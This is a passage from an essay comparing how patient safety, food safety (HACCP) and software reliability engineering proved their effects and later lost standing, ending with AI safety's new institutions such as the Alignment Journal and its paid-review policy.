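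Rules that require a result address the harm directly and let firms choose how to prevent it. But the regulator has to measure the harm and show that the firm was responsible. Medicare could do this reasonably well for infections, which are common and leave a record. The USDA could measure *Salmonella* but not trace it to the plant. For flight software, the harm is so rare that nobody can measure it in time.

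A required method can work in all these cases, and it creates steady demand for a discipline's experts. But firms may produce the required documents and neglect the method's purpose. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they can remain in force after the knowledge behind them is out of date. Coglianese and Lazer note that even official guidance with no legal force can come to bind firms in practice, because following it is the safest way to satisfy an inspector.

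A requirement to fill a specific post is the easiest for an official to check, because it is clear whether a hospital has a nurse executive. It also gives the discipline a permanent representative inside the organization. But the post may achieve little if its holder has no power to stop unsafe work, so it is most useful alongside a required method. American food law combines the two by requiring a qualified individual to prepare a plan that inspectors can read.

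Reliability engineers mainly offered a measurement, so they needed a regulator with a target they could measure. Aviation's target was too strict for them to measure. Their models work much better for ordinary business software, but that software usually had no regulator. A cannery needs the FDA's acceptance and a hospital needs Medicare's money, but a company selling accounting software in the 1990s needed only customers, and most of them never asked for a failure rate.

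## Checking whether practice and outcomes changed

Judging whether a discipline made things safer involves four separate questions: whether organisations adopted its method on paper, whether daily work changed, whether harm fell, and whether the discipline caused the fall. A hospital can announce that it uses a checklist while its surgeons skip it. Even if they use it, patients may die as often as before, and if fewer die, the reason may be a better drug that arrived in the same year. Adoption is by far the easiest of the four to show, and counts of safety plans or trained staff, which show only adoption, can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

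### Three counts of harm in American hospitals

The best-known test of whether American hospitals became safer after *To Err is Human* is *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* by Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010). They randomly sampled ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state they chose because they considered its hospitals leaders in patient safety, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Nurses reviewed 100 admissions from each quarter between 2002 and 2007 using the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as the use of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. They read the records in random order so that getting better at spotting harm could not create a false trend.

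The rate stayed at about 25 harms per 100 admissions throughout, according to Stanford Children's Health, where one of the researchers worked. There was also no clear change in the rates of mild, severe, preventable or unavoidable harms. PSNet's *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), a summary on the US government's patient safety site, concluded that patients might be no safer than ten years earlier.

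The result is weaker than it sounds, because 100 admissions a quarter is a small sample for measuring a trend. For the harms that the hospitals' own reviewers found, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6% a year to a rise of 4%. Over the five years from 2002 to 2007, that amounts to anything from a 27% fall to a 22% rise. The outside reviewers estimated that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third in all, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. The data are therefore consistent with no improvement or a fairly large one. The study also ended before Medicare changed its payment rules in October 2008.

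In a 2022 article, Noel Eldridge and colleagues reported on a much larger sample of about 245,000 patients treated in more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2019. They used data from Medicare's monitoring system, in which reviewers check hospital records for 21 specified harms, such as falls, pressure sores and certain infections.

| Patients admitted for | Harms per 1,000 discharges, 2010 | Harms per 1,000 discharges, 2019 | Fall |
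|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | 36% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | 31% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | 39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | 36% |

For patients with other conditions, the observed rate stayed at 70 from 2012 to 2019. The improvement also began at different times for different groups of patients. *MPSMS data show sharp decline in patient harm from 2010 to 2014* (Mathias, 2016) summarises earlier figures from the same system. Between 2005 and 2011, harms fell by about 8% a year for heart attack patients and 5% for heart failure patients, but did not change significantly for pneumonia or surgical patients.

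Then in 2023 David Bates and colleagues reported at least one adverse event in 23.6% of a random sample of about 2,800 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. The Harvard study of New York hospitals in the 1980s had found 3.7%, so safety seemed not to have improved since then, or even to have declined steeply.

### Why the counts disagree

Most of the gap between 3.7% and 23.6% probably comes from how the researchers counted injuries. The Harvard reviewers counted only injuries that prolonged the hospital stay or disabled the patient, while the Massachusetts researchers, according to NEJM Clinician, counted any injury that required additional monitoring or treatment.

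The North Carolina data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Reviewers there found 588 harms, of which 50 were life-threatening, 17 permanent and 14 fatal. Nearly all the rest were temporary, and only about half of the temporary ones prolonged the stay. Excluding the temporary harms that did not prolong the stay lowers the rate from 25 to about 14 per 100 admissions, which is still nearly four times the New York rate. Some of the remaining difference is due to counting each harm separately when a patient suffered several, and some to a search method that finds more. Patients in the 2000s were also older and took more drugs. Care may have got worse as well, but nobody can establish that by comparing these studies.

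Judgements about preventability vary even more. Reviewers considered 63% of the harms in North Carolina preventable, compared with 23% in Massachusetts. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of such studies, cites estimates of the preventable share from 6% to 83%. A hospital could therefore report fewer preventable harms by changing its reviewers.

Eldridge's results are easier to reconcile with Landrigan's. Medicare's reviewers look for a fixed list of harms, and hospitals have worked hardest on the harms on such lists. If a hospital causes 25 harms per 100 admissions, 5 of them on the list, and prevents 40% of those 5, the listed harms fall from 5 to 3 but the total falls by only 8%, from 25 to 23. A study as small as the one in North Carolina would probably miss that 8% fall. Drugs accounted for more adverse events in Massachusetts than any other cause, and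 Bates and colleagues point out, in an article that The Hospitalist summarises, that harm from drugs is hard to track.

Hospitals' own incident reports cannot show whether care has become safer. Staff voluntarily report only 2% to 8% of harm, according to *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*. A good safety campaign may encourage them to report more, so the number of reports can rise while harm falls.

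I think it most likely that American hospitals have reduced several common harms since about 2005, and that nobody knows whether total harm has fallen. It is even harder to tell how much of the reduction patient safety specialists caused. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* explains that researchers cannot easily use long-term trends to separate the effects of different safety measures, because they seldom have records of which hospitals introduced which measures, and when.

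When researchers have been able to separate a policy's effect from existing trends, the results have sometimes been disappointing. Grace Lee and colleagues examined infections in 398 hospitals before and after Medicare stopped paying extra for them in 2008. Central-line infections had been falling by 4.8% a quarter before the rule and fell by 4.7% a quarter afterwards, so the rule seems to have had no effect. The Michigan intensive care project and others like it may well have caused the earlier decline.

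In *Looking back on the history of patient safety* (2022), Gordon Schiff and Kaveh Shojania, doctors who research patient safety, considered the field a successful social movement and saw a real change in daily work when clinicians openly discussed errors on rounds. But they wrote that no study had convincingly shown that adverse events had fallen across a region, and that hardly any safety measure had both strong evidence and wide use. Medication reconciliation, in which staff compare a patient's drug lists to catch mistakes, had slightly reduced errors without clearly reducing harm. Doctors sometimes overrode nearly all computer alerts meant to stop bad prescriptions.

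Eldridge's article, published later the same year, covers the whole country, so the earlier paper's first statement now needs some qualification. The earlier paper's explanation is still persuasive. Patient safety began with the idea that hospitals should redesign systems instead of blaming people, yet most of its measures consist of training staff or sending them more alerts. Few hospitals have hired more nurses or relieved the pressure to work faster.

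### The surgical checklist in eight cities and in Ontario

The surgical safety checklist, promoted by the World Health Organization, shows that a method can look much better in its first study than in general use. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checking that antibiotics have been given on time, and counting the instruments before the patient leaves the operating room.

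In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32), and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the study, like the Michigan project, had no control group over the same period.

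Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and for 57% afterwards. This makes the result a little harder to believe, because it would be surprising if such a partial change in practice halved the number of deaths by itself. The checklist may have improved teamwork in ways the six steps don't capture, or something else may have changed in the hospitals, where staff knew researchers were watching.

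A much larger test followed in Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in 2010 to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. The hospitals reported using one in nearly every operation. In a 2014 article, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with the three months afterwards, covering more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

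Urbach's team studied enough operations to rule out a halving of deaths, but not a smaller benefit, since the confidence interval ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it would save 60 lives in every 100,000 operations, which would easily justify a few minutes with a checklist.

The surgeon Lucian Leape thought the checklist had disappointing results when its advocates introduced it at hospitals less committed to the teamwork it relies on. Schiff and Shojania recount his admission that, in his years of operating, it had never occurred to him that teamwork was the key to better results. On this view, Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist on paper but changed their daily work much less. This is plausible, because few English intensive care units used their checklist consistently when researchers watched.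 But the only evidence of checklist use in Ontario came from the hospitals' own reports, so nobody can tell whether surgical teams used it badly or used it well and gained little.

A later project in South Carolina partly supports Leape's view. Fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary programme that coached surgical teams in using the checklist. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals and did not fall at the state's other hospitals. This comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed in other ways.

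### Whether HACCP rules prevented illness

Food researchers can measure contamination as well as illness, which gives them an intermediate measure between factory practice and health. The clearest results for meat and poultry come from chicken. In a 2012 article, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, analysts at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), combined surveys of slaughterhouses with national illness data. The share of chicken carcasses contaminated with *Salmonella* fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, the years in which the HACCP rule took effect. They estimated that this decline prevented about 190,000 illnesses a year (range 37,000 to 500,000). A further 13% fall in contamination between 2000 and 2007 had no detectable effect on illness.

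The range is wide because the calculation is indirect. Williams and Ebel had to estimate how many *Salmonella* infections come from chicken and how illness responds to contamination. They also had no comparison group of plants that the rule didn't cover.

Even if the rule reduced contamination, it is unclear whether HACCP plans were responsible. The rule's *Salmonella* limits gave plants a reason to wash and chill carcasses better whether or not they understood hazard analysis. Most of the plants that the USDA examined in depth in 2000 and 2001 had not completed their hazard analyses, yet contamination had already fallen by then. This suggests that many plants improved their results before they had properly learned the method.

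National illness figures are of limited help because there is almost no baseline from before the rule. FoodNet, a network of health departments that actively searches for laboratory-confirmed infections, began only in 1996, and large meat plants had to have HACCP plans from January 1998. By 2010, infections with *E. coli* O157, the strain in the Jack in the Box hamburgers, were 44% below their 1996–1998 average, but *Salmonella* infections had not fallen significantly. FoodNet recorded 17.6 *Salmonella* infections per 100,000 people in 2010 and 17.1 in 2019.

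The meat rule may have worked even though the *Salmonella* figure stayed flat, because people also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles. The government estimated about 1.4 million infections a year at the time, so preventing 190,000 would have reduced the total by about 14%. A rise in infections from other sources could easily have hidden that reduction. A discipline can therefore improve one part of a problem while the public sees no improvement in the whole.

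The trend in *E. coli* O157 infections is encouraging but has too many possible causes to be attributed to HACCP with confidence. In 1994, before the HACCP rule, the USDA made it illegal to sell raw ground beef containing the strain. Meat companies introduced steam treatment and hot-water washes for carcasses and began testing their beef before selling it. Restaurants cooked hamburgers more thoroughly. The best evidence for HACCP is that infections dropped sharply in 2003, after the USDA told beef plants in late 2002 to reconsider their HACCP plans with this strain in mind. However, plants also increased their testing at about the same time.

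The evidence is clearer for the juice rule, which required processors to treat juice in a way that reduced the most dangerous bacteria at least 100,000-fold. Pasteurisation can do this reliably. Jazmin Vojdani and colleagues counted 21 outbreaks from juice between 1995 and 2005, with 1,366 illnesses, and found fewer outbreaks after the rule took effect between 2002 and 2004. With only about two outbreaks a year, the period is too short to establish a firm trend. But some of the later outbreaks came from producers that were exempt from the treatment requirement or had not complied with it, as one would expect if treatment prevented illness.

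The evidence is strongest for canned food, though little of it is statistical. Botulism from commercial cans was already rare before the 1973 rule, so the number of cases could not fall far. In 2007 canned chili sauce poisoned eight people in the first American outbreak from a commercial cannery in about three decades. Investigators traced it to faulty cooking equipment at the plant. The outbreak supports the theory behind the rule, because it occurred when the step the rule controls failed.

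The evidence is thus strongest for canned food and juice, the products for which one would expect HACCP to work best.

### How AT&T measured its gains

Software reliability engineers had some striking success stories, mostly from companies reporting on themselves. John Musa's favourite was the Definity, a telephone exchange that AT&T sold to businesses. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he compares two releases of its software. In the release that used reliability engineering, customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long, and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of exchanges then ran for two years without a serious interruption.

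The last figure is the most impressive because it records real use. If 2,000 exchanges each ran for the full two years, they accumulated 4,000 years of operation. By the same rule that gives the length of a failure-free test, AT&T could then claim with 99% confidence that an exchange would have a serious interruption less often than about once in 870 years (4,000 ÷ 4.6). Musa does not give the same record for the earlier release, so the figure shows that the product was reliable but not how much it had improved.

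The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reliability engineering. In *A software reliability engineering success story*, Jensen (1995), an AT&T engineer on the product, describes several quality initiatives over five years and credits them together. One was Musa's method of testing software in proportion to real use. Another was incremental development, in which programmers build and check the software in small stages. This could have reduced both the problems and the testing time without any reliability model.

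AT&T checked its methods more seriously than most companies did. In May 1991 it approved reliability engineering as a "best current practice", one of only five approved out of 30 proposed. Musa's *Software reliability-engineered testing* reports that a practice typically needed eight to ten projects with documented benefits that were large relative to its costs, and then had to pass review by two boards of senior managers. But this requirement does not show how many projects were unsuccessful.

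The results also depend on which projects volunteered. Musa told Cusick that many people at AT&T resisted the new methods, but that projects in trouble were more willing to change. A project in unusually bad shape will often do better next time whatever its managers try, because part of its trouble was bad luck. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery looks like an effect of the new method. Pronovost's Michigan study had less of this problem because most of the state's intensive care units took part, not just the ones with high infection rates.

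*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, a conference paper by Musa (1999), also reports a survey from late 1997 in which half of Microsoft's development groups had applied reliability engineering, including those working on Windows NT and Word. The groups reported better test coverage, better estimates of how much testing they needed, and more useful criteria for releasing a product. All of these benefits concern how people worked, and none is a failure rate. Musa does not say whether a group had to use the whole method or only part of it to be counted.

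The same paper describes five levels at which companies can adopt Musa's method. A company at the third level sets a failure target and tracks reliability during testing, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails for customers until the fourth. A company could therefore reach the third level without learning whether its users were better off. Musa used plus signs to show the expected improvement in productivity at each level, from none at the lowest to five at the highest, and gave no figures.

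### The companies that did not measure

In their 1998 review, Bill Everett, Samuel Keene and Allen Nikora found that few organisations measured reliability at all, and that some of those that did only looked back at past performance. This contradicts the impression of rapid adoption. Their finding is more credible because all three worked in the field and had reason to report success. They wrote within a year or so of the Microsoft survey, so a large company could apparently use the methods widely while most of the industry ignored them.

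Little had changed nine years later. In *Software Reliability Engineering*, Lyu counted more than 50 organisations that had adopted the methods, but conceded that this was a small share of the world's software producers. He wrote that "every model can find successful cases to justify its existence", but that the field lacked validation across industries. Without it, he feared that modelling might become a merely intellectual exercise. He added that engineers usually collected failure data in the last stages of testing, when it was too late to make fundamental changes to the design.

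High cost does not explain the poor adoption, if Musa's figures are right. He put the initial investment at no more than three working days per person and the running cost at 0.1% to 3% of a project's budget.

In *Software Reliability* (2024), Ram Chillarege, a software engineer who developed a rival approach, describes industry's acceptance of the field as muted. He thinks this is because a failure rate assesses a program but gives only superficial insight into why it fails, so developers cannot act on it. Reliability also became the responsibility of testers, who come last in a project and have less influence than the architects and developers whose decisions cause the failures.

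Chillarege also objects to the definition of failure borrowed from hardware, in which a program either works or does not. A banking application may work for thousands of customers while a late currency feed causes chaos for a few brokers. He says companies resolve more than 90% of the problems reported to them without changing any code, for instance by correcting data, settings or instructions. His method, Orthogonal Defect Classification, records how each failure affected the customer and what staff changed to fix it. If many failures need the same kind of change, managers know which part of their process to improve.

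Chillarege sells consulting services based on his method, so he has an interest in finding fault with the older one, and his evidence is also mostly experience from client projects. He overstates the case a little, since managers can use a failure rate to decide whether to keep testing, and testers can use Musa's operational profile to decide where to spend their time. Cusick reports, from his own observation, that the profile or something like it is very popular with development teams today. This fits Chillarege's argument rather well, because the profile is a part of the older method that people can use to decide what to do.

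Hospital staff cannot tell from an infection rate alone what caused the infections either. But the Michigan teams received five practices to follow along with their monthly figures, so a unit with a bad month could check whether it had followed them. A cannery operator whose thermometer reads too low knows immediately to cook the batch longer, but a developer who learned that a program failed once every 50 hours had no comparable instructions.

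The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that one of the leading types of model often leads to bad decisions in managing software projects. This type assumes that a program steadily improves as programmers repair it, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

Nobody can say whether software reliability engineering reduced failures across the industry, because no one has ever counted them industry-wide.

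### What is known for each field

| | Patient safety | Food safety | Software reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption on paper | Nearly universal in American hospitals, through accreditation and payment rules | Compulsory for most food factories, though many early plans were incomplete | More than 50 organisations by 2007, a small share of the industry |
| Change in daily work | Open discussion of errors is more common; use of checklists was patchy where researchers watched | Well documented for steps such as cooking; hazard analysis was often poor around 2000 | Strong at some companies, but few organisations measured reliability in the 1990s |
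| Fewer harms | Specified harms fell by 31 to 39% for four groups of patients from 2010 to 2019; the trend in total harm is unknown | *E. coli* O157 infections fell by 44% by 2010; *Salmonella* infections did not fall significantly | Unknown, because nobody counted failures across the industry |
| Fewer harms because of the discipline | Probable for central-line infections, uncertain for the surgical checklist, unproven for total harm | Convincing for canned food, likely for juice, plausible for chicken, uncertain for beef | Possible at AT&T, where other improvements happened at the same time |

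## How standing is lost after it has been won

Good results do not necessarily protect a discipline. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded research on preventing central-line infections and helped spread the practices nationwide. The fall in these infections is among patient safety's best-supported successes. Yet *Reimagining the Future of Health Research After Sweeping Cuts* (Hanson and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that about 75% of the agency's staff have left or lost their jobs since January 2025.

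Government cuts are the most visible way for a discipline to lose standing. It can also lose standing less visibly, when the people it was supposed to change take control of it or when practitioners adopt a method developed elsewhere.

### Food safety loses a committee and part of a count

The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods helped settle the seven HACCP principles with its 1992 report. On 6 March 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) abolished it, along with a second committee, on meat and poultry inspection. According to The New Lede's *Decision to axe advisory groups could spell trouble for US food safety* (2025), the department cited a presidential order to pare down the bureaucracy, and a spokesperson said it was eliminating inefficiencies. The two committees together cost only about $300,000 a year (Vishnu Priya N, *USDA closes down two food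 safety committees*, 2025).

The microbiological committee was about to publish recommendations on *Cronobacter*, a bacterium behind an outbreak in powdered infant formula in 2021 and 2022. Randy Worobo, a food scientist on the committee, told The New Lede that the report was now "dead in the water". Food companies also valued the committee, and their scientists served on it. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), consumer, industry and public health groups asked the department to restore both committees. The department had apparently not done so by late 2026.

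The committee was easy to abolish because no law required it. A Federal Register notice describes it as a discretionary committee, which the Agriculture Secretary set up in 1988. The department could dismiss the committee's members by email. The HACCP rules it helped to shape are much harder to remove. A court can narrow such a rule, as one did with the *Salmonella* limits for ground beef, but a department that wants to withdraw one normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments.

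FoodNet, the network that counts laboratory-confirmed infections, survived in reduced form. Since 1 July 2025 its ten state health departments have been required to report only two pathogens, *Salmonella* and the group of *E. coli* that includes O157. Reporting the other six, including *Listeria* and *Campylobacter*, is optional. CDC's *About FoodNet* explains that other systems now monitor the same infections. CDC also said that funding had not kept pace with the cost of tracking all eight, according to Food Safety Tech's *The CDC quietly scaled back FoodNet from Eight to just Two Pathogens*.

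Other systems cover these infections, but they are not a full replacement. FoodNet staff routinely contact more than 700 laboratories and audit them to make sure they report every case. Without such checks, a change in reporting can look like a change in illness. If there are 1,000 infections every year, and laboratories report 80% of them one year and 70% the next, the count falls by an eighth even though the number of infections is the same.

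One of the six optional pathogens, the parasite *Cyclospora*, caused more than 11,000 reported illnesses in 41 states between May and late July 2026, according to CBS News' *How Trump admin cuts have compromised food safety* (2026). The change to FoodNet is not to blame, because FoodNet was never designed to detect outbreaks, and the CDC says the systems that do detect them have not changed. The change is more likely to make it harder for researchers to tell whether such illnesses are becoming more common, or whether a new rule has reduced them.

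### The agency that paid for patient safety research

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would merge the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) into a new Office of Strategy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ merger raises questions about future of safety, quality work*. Congress rejected the reorganisation and gave the agency $345 million for the 2026 fiscal year, only 6.4% less than before. But the agency had already lost every employee who processed grants. Roll Call's *‘Nobody answers’* reported in April 2026 that the agency had spent none of the new money and had returned $80 million of the previous year's funding to the Treasury.

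On 15 July 2026, AHRQ told the holders of 150 research and training awards that it would not continue them. *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards* (Cope, 2026) shows that their funding had stopped a median of 349 days earlier. In its letters, the agency said it was moving its resources to other priorities. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026) reports that patient safety was first on the list of priorities.

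Cope compared that list with the stated subjects of the 134 awards whose letters gave this reason. At least 52 matched one of the priorities, and 21 were about patient safety. Cope works for AcademyHealth, which represents the researchers who lost the money, but the comparison looks fair because it uses the awards' own titles and statements of purpose and leaves out any award that only mentions a priority in passing. About two fifths of the 150 awards were for training researchers rather than for a particular study. The loss of that training may last longest, because a later government can restore a budget faster than it can produce experienced researchers.

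In April the health department told Roll Call that it was reorienting the agency towards the president's priorities and its core mission, and blamed the delay in spending on a government shutdown and a late budget. In its budget request for 2027, the department proposed cutting the agency's funding by a third and called much of the agency's research wasteful or a duplicate of work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

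On 7 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled on the agency's 2025 funding. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* accepts that the department had wide discretion over which projects to fund, but finds that the department broke the law by withholding money. Three weeks later, AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026) said it was still unclear how much of the agency's budget was going to research.

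The government kept patient safety on its list of priorities while it stopped paying many of the people who study it. Public concern about a harm evidently does not guarantee support for the discipline that deals with it.

KFF Health News reports that some doctors had long seen AHRQ as meddling in their practices, and that some Republicans in Congress thought it duplicated the NIH's work. The first Trump administration had already proposed merging the two agencies in 2018.

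### England reorganises its safety bodies twice

England's National Patient Safety Agency was set up in 2001, soon after *An Organisation with a Memory*, and ran the national system for reporting incidents. In 2010 a new coalition government reviewed the public bodies in health care and decided to abolish the agency. Ministers wanted fewer such bodies and less bureaucracy, and thought safety belonged with the new national board that would commission care. The agency closed in June 2012, and that board, now NHS England, took over its main safety work. The work may soon move again, because a bill of May 2026, described in UK Parliament's *Health Bill*, would abolish NHS England and divide its functions between the health department and local bodies.

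The same bill would abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates failures in care without assigning blame and took its present form only in October 2023. Penny Dash recommended this in a July 2025 review of six safety organisations. HSSIB's work would pass to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. The government says in its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), that this would remove duplication and clarify who is responsible for improving safety. By 7 July 2026, a House of Commons committee had reached the clause that would make the transfer (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026).

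The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB, 2026) expects to become a discrete unit inside the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator. The government has a reasonable case for the move, since a hospital that receives overlapping recommendations from several national bodies may struggle to act on any of them. But HSSIB depends on staff telling investigators things they would not tell a regulator. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, notes that the ban on sharing protected material outside the investigation function would continue after the move.

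The CQC itself warned, in a letter quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, that its investigators would know things its inspectors did not, possibly including a danger to patients on which it could not act. Staff may stop talking to investigators if the CQC passes what they say to inspectors, but if it withholds the information and a patient dies, the public will ask why a regulator that knew about the danger did nothing. The CQC had not found a complete solution. It was also an odd place to put HSSIB, because the health secretary had told Parliament in 2025 that the regulator had been letting people down, though he said it was recovering under new management (UK Parliament, *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England*, 2025).

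These governments mostly said that the work was inefficient or that somebody else was already doing it. None argued that food or hospitals were already safe enough. It is probably a warning sign when officials start to call a discipline's institutions duplicates, even if they still praise its aims. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, since public bodies often do overlap.

### Who took over patient safety

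A discipline can also keep its posts and committees but lose control of what they do. *Setting the Stage*, the opening chapter of Wears and Sutcliffe's *Still Not Safe* (2019), asks why reformers understood medical harm as "error" rather than "risk" or "hazard", and who gained control of the reform. Wears was an emergency doctor who had also trained in safety science, and Sutcliffe studies organisations.

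In their book, Wears and Sutcliffe argue that clinicians and hospital managers took over patient safety. In the 1990s doctors had worked with psychologists and engineers who studied accidents in other industries. After *To Err is Human* brought money and attention, clinicians and managers kept some of these safety scientists' vocabulary but gave the scientists little say. The measures they favoured suited the way hospitals already worked, such as counting errors, standardising tasks and training staff. Wears and Sutcliffe think this helped managers control clinical work more than it helped patients.

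The word "error" affects who seems qualified to help. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong drug because two drugs come in nearly identical vials. A manager who sees an error may retrain the nurse and ask a colleague to double-check in future. An engineer who sees a hazard will ask who buys the vials, and whether the hospital could store them apart or choose another supplier. The engineer's remedy will still work when the nurse is tired, but somebody outside the ward has to pay for it.

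Lucian Leape and other leaders of the movement thought that clinicians' ownership made change possible. A psychologist cannot order a surgeon to work differently, and doctors are more likely to listen to respected colleagues. Leape's own history of the movement, *Making Healthcare Safe* (2021), gives much of the credit to people inside health care who persuaded others to change. The Harvard monitoring standards, developed largely by anaesthetists, were accepted easily, which supports this view.

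But the engineer Jeffrey Cooper also helped to write those standards, so clinicians can lead a reform without excluding safety scientists. I think Leape is right about how hospitals adopted safety measures, while Wears and Sutcliffe better explain why so many of them were weak. Their explanation fits Schiff and Shojania's criticism of training and alerts, but it does not prove that safety scientists would have done better, because hospitals might have ignored advice that was more expensive to follow.

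Patient safety was open to this kind of takeover from early on because Pennsylvania's law required no training for safety officers. If everyone in health care counts as a patient safety practitioner, as Emanuel and colleagues proposed, specialists have little basis to object when people without their training take charge. The early sign is that an organisation fills safety posts with people who have never studied the subject, then responds to most incidents with more training.

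### Google's error budgets

Software reliability engineering had less standing to lose, but another practice gained much of the standing it might have won. In 2003 Ben Treynor Sloss began building a team of software engineers at Google to keep its services running. Google called this work site reliability engineering, which has the same initials as the older field. Its engineers described their methods in a 2016 book, *Site Reliability Engineering*, and many other software firms adopted them. The practice grew out of running large websites and drew little on the older field's research on reliability growth models.

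The team first agrees with the product's managers how reliable the service should be. The target is deliberately below 100%, because perfect reliability would be enormously expensive and users would hardly notice the last fraction. The remainder is the error budget, the amount of failure the team may allow. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for 30 days is

(1 − 0.999) × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

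Suppose a faulty update takes the service down for 25 minutes. A week later, another fault makes one request in ten fail for an hour, which counts as 6 minutes if requests arrive evenly. The team has 12.2 minutes left in its budget. A further 15-minute outage would exceed it, and the team would normally stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service met its target again.

Engineers take turns being on call, when an automatic alert can summon them at any hour. A target of 99.99% leaves a budget of only 4.3 minutes of downtime in 30 days, so an engineer who takes five minutes to respond to a complete outage has already exceeded it. A service with that target needs software that recovers without waiting for a person. Google also tries to limit such operational work to half of its reliability engineers' time, so that they can use the rest to remove the causes of repeated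 failures. After a serious incident, they write an account that looks for causes instead of blaming a colleague, much as patient safety's founders recommended.

The central idea of the error budget was not new, since Musa's method also included setting a failure target suited to a company's users. But Chillarege complained that a failure rate does not help developers to act, whereas an error budget comes with an agreed action. It also settles a common quarrel in software firms between developers, who want to release new features, and the people who run the service, who want nothing to change, because both can look at the same number.

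Websites also had practical advantages. A web service can record every request, so the company knows how often the service failed and how much people used it, which earlier software makers seldom knew. A web service may also change many times a day, without the long test that a growth model needs to predict reliability. An error budget can still be used because it only requires the company to keep counting requests and failures.

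Error budgets suit failures that a company can tolerate and quickly reverse. They would not suit a radiation machine, for which no number of overdoses is acceptable. An error budget also covers only the failures a team chooses to measure, so a service that promptly returns wrong answers may appear fully available. Google's practice therefore did nothing to solve Butler and Finelli's problem of showing in advance that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. It took over the part of the field where measurement was easiest and most of the potential users worked.

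The early sign of this kind of loss is that practitioners build their own tools for a problem that researchers in the discipline regard as theirs, and do not feel they need the discipline's literature. People inside the field can easily miss this. When Musa complained in 2006 about endless refinements to old models, Google's team had already been working for about three years.

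## AI safety's journal, credentials and audit requirements in late 2026

AI safety researchers are setting up the same kinds of institution that food inspectors and patient safety specialists did, but much faster. Their new journal opened to all authors in October 2026, the best-known certificates date from 2025, and six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

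### A journal for a field that grew up online

AI safety researchers long published much of their work on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or as preprints, which authors post without peer review. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping communities, many of them connected to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), both recruited newcomers and produced the field's knowledge, so that each activity reinforced the other. Outsiders could not easily tell whether experts had checked a popular forum post or the author's friends had liked it.

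The founders of the Alignment Journal make a similar complaint from inside the field. They think forum posts rarely get deep expert review unless they are very popular. They also think machine learning conferences focus too much on short-term capabilities, and that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature.

At first the journal took papers by invitation only. It opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published. Together the four papers needed nine reviewers, and the journal had found three.

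The journal has eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who works on safety at OpenAI. One senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind. Such a board would be hard to staff without anyone from the big AI companies, but some papers will criticise those companies' methods. An adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

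Donors fund the Alignment Journal. According to the journal, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund covered its first year, with supplemental support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The journal therefore does not need to find subscribers, unlike the milk inspectors' second journal, but it depends on a few supporters, as the National Patient Safety Foundation did before the American Medical Association withdrew its money.

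The journal's most unusual policy is to pay reviewers. The founders published a tentative schedule, which in dollars comes to

payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + 300 for writing the summary

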